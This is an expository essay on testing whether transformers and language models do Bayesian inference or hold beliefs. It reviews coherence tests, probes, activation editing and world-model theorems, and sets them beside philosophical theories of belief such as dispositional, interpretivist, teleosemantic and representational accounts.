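Most models stayed within the intervals over 25 generated flips. The main exception was GPT-4, with the 0.3 and 0.5 coins. Models left the intervals more often over 100 flips. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

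Falck and colleagues also tested whether each model's uncertainty shrank like the spread of a Bayesian agent's posterior, which is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of flips seen. They estimated each model's spread from the proportions of heads in the sequences it generated. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

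Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that these models' learning from examples in a prompt is Bayesian. That conclusion is fair for inference about a fixed coin, but text contains many other kinds of sequence, and a language model could reasonably assign some probability to a list of results changing character or ending. Falck and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may keep updating a belief about which kind of task it is in. A Bayesian agent with that wider prior could fail the tests for the same reason as the agent that expects a new coin. Whether or not the model is Bayesian, the company in the drug trial would have a problem, because it knows that the order of the patients is irrelevant.

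Small errors can also build up. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. In early experiments, Falck and colleagues often saw poor approximations on long sequences, so they relied mainly on short ones. The short-sequence failures on normally distributed numbers are therefore stronger evidence than the drift over 100 coin flips.

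### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but ask how much those effects add to log loss. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.6 after heads-tails and 0.4 after tails-heads. The reference agent gives 1/2 both times, so the network's error is 0.029 bits in either order. The network's two predictions average to 1/2, so the whole error comes from its sensitivity to order. Chlon and colleagues prove that, in general, the average error over orderings equals the error of the averaged prediction plus the extra error from using only one ordering, which is never negative.

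They measured two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 binary observations, the models' predictions had errors of 0.020 and 0.011 bits relative to the Bayesian ones. With four possible outcomes, the errors were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (These figures are for predictions mixed with 1% of a uniform guess.)

After 256 flips, not knowing the coin's bias adds only about 0.003 bits to a Bayesian agent's loss on the next flip. The smaller model's extra loss of 0.020 bits is roughly seven times as large, though it is still small compared with the one bit of loss per flip on a fair coin.

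Chlon and colleagues also prove that low error limits how much predictions can vary with the order of the flips. For an average error of 0.020 bits, their bound allows a typical (root-mean-square) difference of up to 0.17 between the predictions after two random orderings of the same flips. A model can therefore be nearly Bayesian by log loss even if its predictions depend noticeably on order.

Long prompts also reveal little about the prior. After 64 heads in 256 flips, the observed frequency is 0.250, the rule of succession gives 0.252, and almost any smooth prior gives something similar. Short prompts are more informative because the observed frequency gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet, whereas the model's predictions, averaged over orderings, gave unseen symbols a probability of up to 0.68 after one example. Chlon and colleagues found the models closer to the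 Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency, by the widest margin when there were few examples.

### Recovering a prior from generated sequences

If a system is coherent, the sequences it generates can reveal its prior. For example, three Bayesian agents might all give the first coin flip a 1/2 probability of heads. The first believes that every coin is fair, the second that a coin's probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the third that θ is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. If each agent generates many sequences of several hundred flips, the proportion of heads in each sequence will cluster near 0.5 for the first agent, cluster near 0.2 and 0.8 for the second, and spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the third.

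Aswadi and colleagues apply this method, called predictive Monte Carlo, to transformers trained on known task distributions:

1. Give the network a prompt, or no prompt at all.
2. Draw the next observation from the network's prediction, add it to the sequence, and repeat until the sequence is long.
3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence, for example by its proportion of heads.
4. Repeat many times. The estimates approximate the network's implicit prior if there was no prompt, and its implicit posterior if there was one.

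A small transformer was trained on sequences of 511 flips from the coin game with a uniform prior. When it generated 1,000 sequences without a prompt, their proportions of heads closely followed the uniform prior. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, the proportions closely followed the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for that prior.

The smoothing predictor shows why both comparisons are necessary. When it generates its own flips, it eventually produces only heads or only tails, so the method would recover a prior containing only two-headed and two-tailed coins. A Bayesian agent with that prior would be certain of heads after seeing one head, but the smoothing predictor gives heads a probability of only 0.55, so its recovered prior and posterior are inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

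Aswadi and colleagues present the method as a way to find out what prior and posterior a network "has actually internalized". However, the method uses only outputs, so a complete lookup table with the same outputs would yield the same histograms. The method adds a practical way to combine predictions from many histories, which is useful because a single prediction can't distinguish between priors that agree on it.

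They then used three harder kinds of task: draws from an urn with 12 kinds of ball, linear regression with eight weights, and Markov chains with ten states. The networks trained on only a few tasks (eight urns, eight sets of regression weights or four Markov chains) had implicit priors that matched the list of training tasks. After prompts from those tasks, their posteriors matched the Bayesian posteriors for that list, though less closely for the Markov chains.

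With more training tasks, the implicit posteriors moved towards those of the wider distribution the tasks came from, as the predictions had in the earlier comparisons. For urns, this shift appeared in the implicit posteriors but not in the predictions over a 16-draw prompt. Aswadi and colleagues explain that early in a sequence, the network behaves more like the agent for the training list. The generated sequences continued to 255 draws, so the two measures may have disagreed because they covered different histories.

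On prompts from new tasks, the urn and Markov networks with few training tasks matched about as closely as before, but the regression network's implicit posterior matched neither the agent for the training list nor the agent for the wider distribution. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations and can't choose between them. The network may have a posterior unlike either agent's, or its generated sequences may not be coherent enough for the estimates to represent a posterior at all.

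### When generated sequences leave the training histories

In Aswadi and colleagues' experiments, the completed sequences were never longer than those in training, but their content could still be unusual. Training averages the network's errors over sequences that the training tasks produce, whereas a generated sequence is drawn from the network's own probabilities, including its mistakes.

Suppose every training coin has two heads or two tails, and after a run of heads the network still gives tails a probability of 0.001. This adds only about 0.001 nats to the loss on each flip. But if the network generates 400 flips, it has a 33% chance of producing at least one tail, which creates a history that no training coin can produce. The reference agent has no prediction for that history, and the rest of the sequence depends on how the network responds to it. If the generated sequences fail a coherence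 test, the failure might come entirely from histories that training did not constrain.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) trained two small transformers on sequences of 1,024 flips with a uniform prior, one for 600 steps and the other for 50,000. Each network then generated 16 sequences of 10,001 flips. Fortini and colleagues acknowledge that everything after flip 1,024 was outside the training distribution, but the conditions they wanted to check concern behaviour as the sequence length goes to infinity.

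These networks receive no information about the order of earlier flips, so their predictions automatically ignore it. As the streak predictor shows, that doesn't make the sequences exchangeable. Fortini and colleagues therefore measured drift, the change that a predictor expects in its own next prediction:

drift = g × g₁ + (1 − g) × g₀ − g,

where g is the current probability of heads, g₁ is the prediction after one more head, and g₀ is the prediction after one more tail. The rule of succession always has zero drift. The streak predictor's drift after one head is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5 − 2/3, or 0.1. Because a coin has only two results, this takes three predictions and no random sampling.

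A trained network's drift is never exactly zero, so the tests check how quickly it fades. Fortini and colleagues' weaker conditions allow upward and downward drifts to cancel when added along a sequence. An older, stronger condition adds up the sizes of the drifts, so they cannot cancel. Both networks' results were consistent with the weaker conditions, although the briefly trained network still had some visible bias. Neither network met the stronger condition.

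Under the weaker conditions, a network's predictions converge along each sequence, and the width of its implicit posterior can be estimated from its past predictions. Under the rule of succession, flip k moves the prediction by roughly 1/k of the gap between the result and the prediction. Multiplying each movement by k roughly recovers that gap, and the average of the squared gaps estimates the variance of a single flip. Dividing this by n gives the approximate variance of the posterior after n flips. For a fair coin and 200 flips, the variance is 0.25/200, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.035. In Fortini and colleagues' example with 200 flips, the estimate from a trained network closely matched the exact posterior.

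Predictions can settle down without the right prior, as the smoothing predictor's do. The result still provides evidence about new histories, because a network whose predictions became erratic after flip 1,024 would probably have failed the test. If these networks had failed, researchers would have had to repeat the test within 1,024 flips to tell whether the networks lacked coherence or could not handle longer inputs. Fortini and colleagues did not test TabPFN, a much larger transformer for tables of data, against their conditions. They report that earlier work found it violated the martingale property, but that tests of a weaker condition were inconclusive because of sampling noise.

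### Decoding a belief state

A lookup table can pass every coherence test, so some researchers examine the network's internal activity. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of symbols generated by systems with hidden states. An observer who knows how such a system works can update the probability of each hidden state after every symbol, and these probabilities form the belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

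Shai and colleagues recorded a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They then fitted a linear probe, which estimates each probability in the belief state as a weighted sum of those numbers. The probe recovered the pattern of belief states in the triangle, even when it was a complicated fractal. The residual stream also held extra information about later symbols. Predicting the next symbol doesn't require this information, because two belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol and different ones after that.

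A probe may decode a belief that the network does not use in its predictions. For coins with θ equal to 0.2 or 0.8, each head adds ln 4 to the log odds in favour of the 0.8 coin, and each tail subtracts the same amount. A network could store every flip in its own memory slot, as +1 or −1, and use the whole record to look up an answer. A linear probe could then recover the log odds perfectly by adding up the slots, even though the network never adds them up itself.

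The probabilities are harder to decode from such a memory. When heads lead by one, two and three, the probability that the coin is the 0.8 coin is 0.800, 0.941 and 0.985 respectively. No weighted sum of the slots reproduces these probabilities for every history, so decoding them linearly is better evidence than decoding the log odds. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network is a useful control, because a large random network can also preserve its input history (the reservoir effect).

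Aswadi and colleagues note another limit of this kind of probe. It shows that a posterior is encoded, but fitting the probe requires the true posterior. The researcher therefore has to choose a reference agent first, as in a comparison of outputs.

### Probes on new histories

A probe fitted and tested on training histories can miss the same failures as a behavioural test on those histories. For example, the earlier predictor for coins with biases of 0.25 and 0.75 stops counting after 50 flips, so at flip 100 its memory contains only the lead at flip 50. On the training coins, a probe could still decode the reference agent's posterior from that memory nearly perfectly, even in held-out episodes. With a fair coin, the lead can change sides after flip 50, and the probe would then favour a different training coin from the one the reference agent favours.

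To detect this, an experimenter can fit the probe on training histories, freeze it, and test it on histories from the fair coin. If the probe still recovers the reference agent's posterior, the network still encodes that posterior in the same way and has kept updating it correctly. As with predictions, the result depends on which reference agent the experimenter chooses.

If the frozen probe fails, fitting a new probe on some of the fair-coin histories and testing it on the rest helps explain why. No new probe could recover flips 51 to 100 from the predictor that stops counting, because its memory doesn't contain them. A new probe might succeed on a network that stores every flip, which would show that the evidence is available in a different form, but not that the network uses it for its predictions.

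### Changing the decoded belief

To find out whether a network uses a decoded belief, an experimenter has to change the belief and check whether the predictions change. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.25 and another with probability 0.75. If heads lead by two, the probability that the network is seeing the 0.75 coin is 0.9, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.7. The experimenter then edits the network's activity so that the decoded probability of the 0.75 coin becomes 0.1. If the network uses this belief, its prediction should fall to 0.3.

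The next flip allows a stricter test. If it lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the edited probability from 0.1 to 0.25, and the prediction should become 0.375. A network could pass the first test and fail this one if the edited activity affects only the current output. A transformer could also fail because it can read the original flips again at every step, so the experimenter may have to edit the activity at earlier positions too.

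Chlon and colleagues study the same question in Qwen2.5 using activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity on one input with activity from another. They aim to test whether the sufficient statistics that a probe can decode also affect the model's predictions.

Removing activity is a cruder intervention than editing it. Yan and colleagues removed the directions that distinguish a network's main training tasks and showed that the network used them, but this did not show that the directions encoded a posterior. The removal had much less effect on new tasks, so a network would also have to pass the editing tests on unfamiliar histories.

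### Fine-tuning on small new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a method that needs no probe. They fine-tuned trained networks on small new datasets whose answers depend on the state of a supposed world model, then examined how the networks extrapolated. A network that organises its inputs by that state should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

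In the coin game, a researcher could teach a network a new label for heads-tails-heads and see which label it gives to tails-heads-heads. The counting agent would give both histories the same label, because both put it in the same state. A lookup table with separate entries would learn nothing about the second history from the first. Unlike tests of the original predictions, this test can distinguish the counting agent from the lookup table even when both follow the rule of succession perfectly.

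Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions were accurate, but when they fine-tuned it on new physics tasks, it did not extrapolate according to Newton's laws. They found similar failures in other domains and concluded that the networks behaved as if they relied on rules specific to the original task.

The result is evidence against the claim that accurate prediction alone leads a network to organise what it learns around the true state. It is weaker evidence that the network contains no such state. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it may build the new answers from other features that are easier to use, even if the state is also present. A network that tracks heads and tails correctly might learn the new label from the last flip. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both end in heads, so the network would pass the test above for the wrong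 reason, but it would fail on heads-heads-tails. An experimenter therefore needs several new tasks and many pairs of histories.

An agent could also pass a transfer test but extrapolate badly after fine-tuning, because the additional training changed the mechanism that produced the correct response.

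## How much agreement outside training an attribution of belief requires

Experiments can show what a network does on a new task, and sometimes how it does it. Whether they show that the network has beliefs also depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have given at least four answers, which differ most over systems that do well on their training tasks and badly on others.

The predictor that stops counting after 50 flips is such a system, since it is nearly optimal on its training coins, which land heads with probability 0.25 or 0.75. Suppose a network that has learned this rule is given a fair coin. Heads lead by 27 to 23 after 50 flips, but tails lead by 52 to 48 after 100. The reference agent then favours the 0.25 coin by 81 to 1 and predicts heads with probability 0.26. The network still favours the 0.75 coin by 81 to 1 and predicts heads with probability 0.74. It might have a belief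 about the coin that resists new evidence, a belief that is simply false, or no belief about the coin.

### Beliefs as dispositions

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that the strength of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. On his view, a belief need never lead to an action, as long as it would in suitable circumstances. He compared this to arsenic, which is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does.

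On this view, agreement outside training is part of having the belief. Two commuters may cross the same bridge every morning, one because she thinks the ferry is slower and the other out of habit. If the bridge closed and they had to choose between the ferry and a slow bus, they might choose differently. This difference in what they would do exists even if the bridge never closes. The policy of always pulling lever A has no belief about lever B in this sense, because no evidence about B would change its choice under any payoffs.

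Nobody has the right dispositions in every circumstance. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. In the pond game, people typically adjusted only about half as much as a Bayesian would to new pairings of prior and noise. If belief required perfect agreement everywhere, people would have no beliefs about money or ponds. Some circumstances, such as a blow to the head or a change to a network's weights, also change the agent instead of revealing what it believes.

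Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional view of belief, on which believing something means fitting a familiar cluster of dispositions well enough, other things being equal. The cluster includes dispositions to feel surprise and to draw conclusions as well as to act. Unusual circumstances can excuse a lapse, and a person who fits half the cluster is in between believing and not believing.

This makes the view plausible for people, but applying it to a network takes a lot of judgement. A new payoff or a forced pull seems a fair test of a belief about a lever. An input vector that stands for neither heads nor tails seems less fair, since it isn't evidence about a coin. Experimenters can reach any verdict if they decide which tests are fair after seeing the results, so they have to decide beforehand.

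### Reading beliefs off choices

Ramsey also wanted to put numbers on beliefs. He sketched a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, probabilities and utilities can describe the agent. A utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. Leonard Savage published the best-known version of the theorem in 1954. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring an agent's beliefs from justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like, two problems that people often confuse.

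Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe the typical representation theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) whose expected utilities rank the options as the agent does. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water.

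The theorem shows that the agent acts as if it had those beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't a human teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his dispositions to act stay the same. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that such theorems don't show that the constructed probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief.

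"As if" beliefs are even easier to attribute to pure predictors. Any predictor, including the network that stops counting, gives a probability to every sequence of flips, so it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that assigns probability 1 to the flips following exactly those probabilities. The existence of a prior that fits a network is therefore no evidence that the network has beliefs.

The claim that the probabilities are unique also relies on the standard theorems' assumption that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which state of the world the agent is in. Meacham and Weisberg note that the theorems can't correctly represent agents for whom it does. The table compares two agents that face the 0.25 and 0.75 coins. The neutral agent values a point equally with either coin, while the partial agent values it nine times as much with the 0.75 coin as with the 0.25 coin.

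| | Neutral agent | Partial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the 0.75 coin | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of a point with the 0.25 coin | 1 | 1 |
| Value of a point with the 0.75 coin | 1 | 9 |
| Probability of the 0.75 coin after two heads | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of heads on the next flip | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sure payment worth as much as a point on heads | 0.7 | 0.7 |

After two heads, a bet that pays a point on heads is worth 0.5 × 1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 9 × 0.75 = 3.5 to the partial agent. A sure point is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. The bet is therefore worth 0.7 of a sure point to both the partial agent and the neutral agent, although they disagree about the chance of heads.

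Testing the agents on more histories doesn't help, because each flip multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor and so keeps the products of probability and value in the same proportion. As long as the experimenter rewards them in points, the two agents make the same choices after every history, including those that neither would reach on its own, so even complete agreement outside training would not determine what they believe.

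*The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* raises the same problem for meta-trained agents that act, since different combinations of a reward model and a world model can produce the same behaviour. For sequence prediction, it finds that only the correct model is optimal for the training objective. That objective gives equal weight to errors on every coin, but the agent might not. If the partial agent cared nine times as much about its log loss on the 0.75 coin, it would report 0.7 after two heads while believing 0.5. The designer chose what the training score rewards, and we would have to assume that the agent values the same thing.

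Lyle Zynda (2000) found another ambiguity, which remains even when utilities don't depend on the state. Suppose we replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that impossibility gets 1 and certainty gets 10. An agent with p = 0.7 for heads then has b = 7.3 for heads and 3.7 for tails, which violates the probability axioms. But if the agent also adds up b × u − u instead of p × u, where u is the utility of each outcome, it makes all the same choices as before. For example, a point on heads and a sure payment of 0.7 tie under both rules. Under the new one, the point on heads scores 7.3 − 1 = 6.3, and the sure payment scores 0.7 × (7.3 − 1) + 0.7 × (3.7 − 1) = 6.3.

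One could reply that b is only p in different units, like a temperature in Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that anyone who thinks degrees of belief are real has to say whether such representations describe different psychologies or the same one in different notation. The partial agent is a harder case, because it disagrees with the neutral agent about how likely heads is.

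Inferring actual beliefs from "as if" beliefs requires a further assumption, and Meacham and Weisberg examine five. The first is that people maximise expected utility, but experiments show that they reliably don't. The second is that they do so approximately, but rival theories of choice approximate people better. The third is that the theorem would give people's actual beliefs if their preferences met its conditions, but nobody has evidence about such people. The fourth defines degrees of belief as the numbers in the theorem, and the fifth proposes those numbers as a better replacement for the everyday notion. Under either of these last two, most people have no degrees of belief, and anyone who has them maximises expected utility by definition.

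These objections count against attributing beliefs on the basis of choices alone. They are weaker against Schwitzgebel's view, on which belief involves much more than choices. Meacham and Weisberg themselves stress that beliefs are connected to fear, perception and memory, and give the example of people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would leave the room to avoid touching one. However, choices and predictions may make up most of a network's behaviour.

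### Beliefs as the best way to predict a system

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described how to predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, then working out what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. Dennett argued that if this strategy predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it does.

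A player who knows nothing about a chess program's code can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see an undefended queen. This assumption is useful even though it only helps predict chess moves, so an attribution of belief can be limited to one domain. It can also come in degrees, since predictions can be better or worse. Similarly, in the coin game, one can use the reference agent to predict a good network's responses to a million histories from two counts.

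For Dennett, attributing beliefs to a system is justified only if it predicts behaviour that a comparably short description without them would miss. This is his answer to the apparent counterexample of the bank machine, whose behaviour we can predict quite well by treating it as a diligent teller. "It pays out if the card and number match" predicts everything the machine does, and adding a work ethic predicts nothing more. For a chess program, any comparably short description without beliefs and goals would miss most of the moves. Dennett could also accept that the neutral and partial agents are equally good descriptions of one system, and say that no fact about the system determines which is right. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that the probability an agent assigns to heads is either 0.7 or 0.5.

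Even on Dennett's view, an attribution of belief has to support some predictions about changed situations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites him when describing agents as systems that would act differently if they knew the consequences of their actions had changed. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit changes them when its costs change.

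### Models derived from success under change

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision from partial observations, where the decision affects its score but nothing else in the environment. Someone then changes the environment by a local intervention, which alters one variable without regard to the others, or by choosing at random among several such interventions. The agent is told what the change is but gets no further training. They prove that if the agent responds optimally to all such changes, its policy determines the full causal model of everything that affects the score.

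A coin illustrates the idea of the proof. An agent scores a point for calling a flip correctly, and it knows that the coin lands heads with probability p. We don't know p, but we can tell the agent that a device will force the coin to tails with probability q. It should then call heads only if (1 − q) × p is more than 1/2. We raise q from zero until the agent switches to calling tails. If it switches at q = 1/3, then p = 1/(2 × 2/3) = 0.75. We can therefore work out the agent's probability from its choices under a range of changes, without the agent ever reporting it. Richens and Everitt's algorithm uses such switching points to reconstruct the causal relations in more complicated environments.

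We can infer p less precisely from an imperfect agent. If we allow an expected loss of up to 0.1 points per call, the same agent might switch anywhere between q = 0.27 and q = 0.40, and we would infer a p between 0.68 and 0.83. In general, the error grows in proportion to the allowed loss when that loss is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find approximately optimal policies.

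The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the environment, which excludes tasks where one response is always right. It also holds only for "almost all" environments. In finely tuned exceptions, a variable might affect the spread of the scores but not their average, and then no choice would reveal it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals and keep the environment fixed. Their agent sees the complete state of a finite environment whose rules don't change and in which every state is reachable from every other. It receives a goal made up of up to n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the policy then determines the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

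√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition's true probability P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best success rate, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.105 with goals of up to 51 steps and at most 0.033 with goals of up to 501 steps. Even for an agent that achieves only 10% of the best rate, the error is at most 0.1 with 501 steps. Rare transitions are less constrained relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, the error for the 90% agent with 51 steps can be nearly 0.007, about seven times P.

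The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, so that its action shows which one it considers more likely to succeed. For example, suppose a lever works with probability 0.6, and the agent can aim for either at most k successes in ten pulls or more than k. The chance of at most five successes is 37%, and the chance of at most six is 62%, so a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches six. With more pulls, the switching point gives a more precise estimate of the lever's probability.

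Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach with its very next action while its policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities. An optimal policy for a single reward may need no model either, as "always A" shows. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 doesn't show that such a policy needs a model, though people often cite it for the claim that every good controller must model what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem is just a deterministic policy, which could give the same action in every state. A policy must contain information about the transition probabilities only when the agent has to do well across a range of goals or a range of changes.

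An agent needs different information to handle a range of goals than to handle a range of interventions. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change together, where one causes the other. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which is the cause, because the transition probabilities are the same either way, but it has to know this to cope with interventions on one of the variables.

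Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. They generated environments with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

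The Richens theorems go further than Savage's by recovering the environment's actual probabilities from competent behaviour. A representation theorem like Savage's may assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, which needn't have learned anything. But the Richens theorems only describe agents that are right about their environment. To recover an agent's own, possibly mistaken model, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent has one and acts nearly optimally according to it.

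The results of Richens and colleagues also don't settle whether an agent has beliefs. A policy is "informationally equivalent" to a model if each can be worked out from the other, and a huge lookup table with an entry for every change or goal meets this condition. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. No finite set of transfer tests can establish that an agent copes with every change the theorem covers.

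The 2025 theorem also doesn't fully cover meta-training, because the agent can't see which task it faces. Treating the agent's evidence as the visible state doesn't directly solve this. The theorem requires that the agent can return to earlier states, but the count of wins on a lever only goes up during an episode. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim, as its title indicates, to agents that don't see everything.

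### Beliefs as states with a function

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske start from a state's history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, and a diseased heart still has that function. An inner state can likewise have the function of indicating something, and it keeps that function even when it is wrong.

Dretske's best-known example is a bacterium from the northern hemisphere that contains tiny magnets. These guide it down along the Earth's magnetic field, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would harm it. If someone moves the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, the same mechanism guides it up towards the oxygen. One can say that the bacterium now misrepresents where safety lies, rather than that it no longer represents anything.

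The argument for this view is that it must be possible for beliefs to be false. If an agent had a belief only where it responded correctly, it could never be mistaken. An agent that fails outside training may therefore be acting on a false belief, like a traveller in Britain who looks left before crossing the road because they expect traffic from that side.

The bacterium example also raises the main objection. The mechanism helped the bacterium's ancestors by pointing towards magnetic north, deeper water and less oxygen at once. If its function was to indicate magnetic north, it works perfectly in the south and misrepresents nothing. The same problem arises in training whenever two things always occur together on the training tasks, because the loss is the same whichever one the agent tracks.

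Millikan replies by asking what explains the success. Pointing north helped the bacteria only because less oxygen lay in that direction, so the state is about oxygen. This narrows down what the state could be about, but perhaps not to one thing, since deeper water could explain the success about as well.

On this view, every entry in a lookup table built by tallying the training flips has a history of the relevant kind, and perhaps a function. An identical table produced by chance would have neither. Critics find it odd that two identical systems could differ in what they believe. Millikan and Dretske can answer that a thing's function depends on its origin, just as an exact copy of a coin is a forgery if it was made outside the mint.

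If every wrong answer outside training counts as a false belief, no result could count against attributing beliefs to the network. An attribution of belief therefore has to start with a particular inner state that carried information during training and that training preserved for that reason. A record of the network's answers is not enough to identify that state.

### Beliefs as the right kind of process

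If a complete lookup table has no beliefs, as Block's argument about intelligence suggests, then belief depends on the process that produces the behaviour. Jerry Fodor defended a well-known version of this view, in which a belief is an inner representation that plays a particular role in reasoning and action. On this view, agreement outside training is only evidence of the right process. A lookup table could match Bayes-optimal behaviour on every task without believing anything. An agent that works by counting could have beliefs and still make mistakes in long episodes because its counters had reached their limit.

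Opponents reply that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without knowing anything about brains. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept this but argue that large language models (LLMs) are a different case. People share an evolutionary history and much of their culture, so their behaviour is a good guide to what is going on inside them. A language model shares neither our kind of brain nor our evolutionary history, has a limited range of behaviour, and can't be paid for an honest forecast. However, researchers can read and edit every number inside it.

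Representational and dispositional accounts of belief can also be combined. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) proposes "dispositional representationalism", a Fodor-style theory that explains degrees of belief partly by our dispositions to form representations.

Defenders of this position still have to say which process is the right one. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest four requirements for a belief-like representation in a language model. All of them come in degrees:

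- *Accuracy* requires that what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence* requires it to respect logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- *Uniformity* requires the same method of decoding to work across different subjects.
- *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

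Herrmann and Levinstein argue from failed attempts that accuracy isn't enough to attribute belief. A probe by Azaria and Mitchell identified true statements with high accuracy, but the test statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probe on some other negated sentences. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

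The uniformity criterion comes closest to requiring agreement outside training, but it applies to how truth is decoded from the model's activity, not to the model's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activity that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Such a model might still track truth piecemeal, but it would have no single representation of it.

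Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a representation that works differently for every subject would be of little use to researchers. What counts as uniform can also change as decoding tools improve. They are only proposing when it is fruitful to call a representation a belief, so this need not mean that whether a system has beliefs depends on our tools, which would seem strange.

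To check whether a model uses a representation, researchers edit the representation and watch the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the representation. But the effect of a belief depends on what else the system is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but their outputs would differ. Unlike this method, the Richens theorems don't require access to the system's internals, but they don't show that the agent uses the model they recover.

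Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, although they mention that one might ask for some consistency within a single conversation. This question is central for a meta-trained network because, even if the network satisfied all four requirements after each history considered separately, the case for calling it Bayesian would still depend on how it moved from one state to the next.

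### Four verdicts on one network

The network that stops counting has the right dispositions for the first 50 flips, even on a fair coin. After that, it would still accept bets as if it were confident that the coin was the 0.75 one, so by Ramsey's standard it has a strong belief. But it has no disposition to revise that belief. For Schwitzgebel, this probably puts it between believing and not believing, since readiness to revise is one of the dispositions that usually make up belief. The network also stops revising on the training coins, which leaves it favouring the wrong coin in about one episode in 26,000, so the absence of fair coins from training doesn't excuse the lapse.

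Dennett would ask which description predicts best. Describing the network as the reference agent predicts it very well on training coins. On fair coins, the lead sometimes switches between heads and tails after flip 50, and that description then predicts badly. "It makes up its mind after 50 flips" is almost as short, works in both cases, and still describes a believer. If the network had instead answered erratically after unfamiliar sequences, no such description would have helped, and the attribution of belief could have covered only the training tasks.

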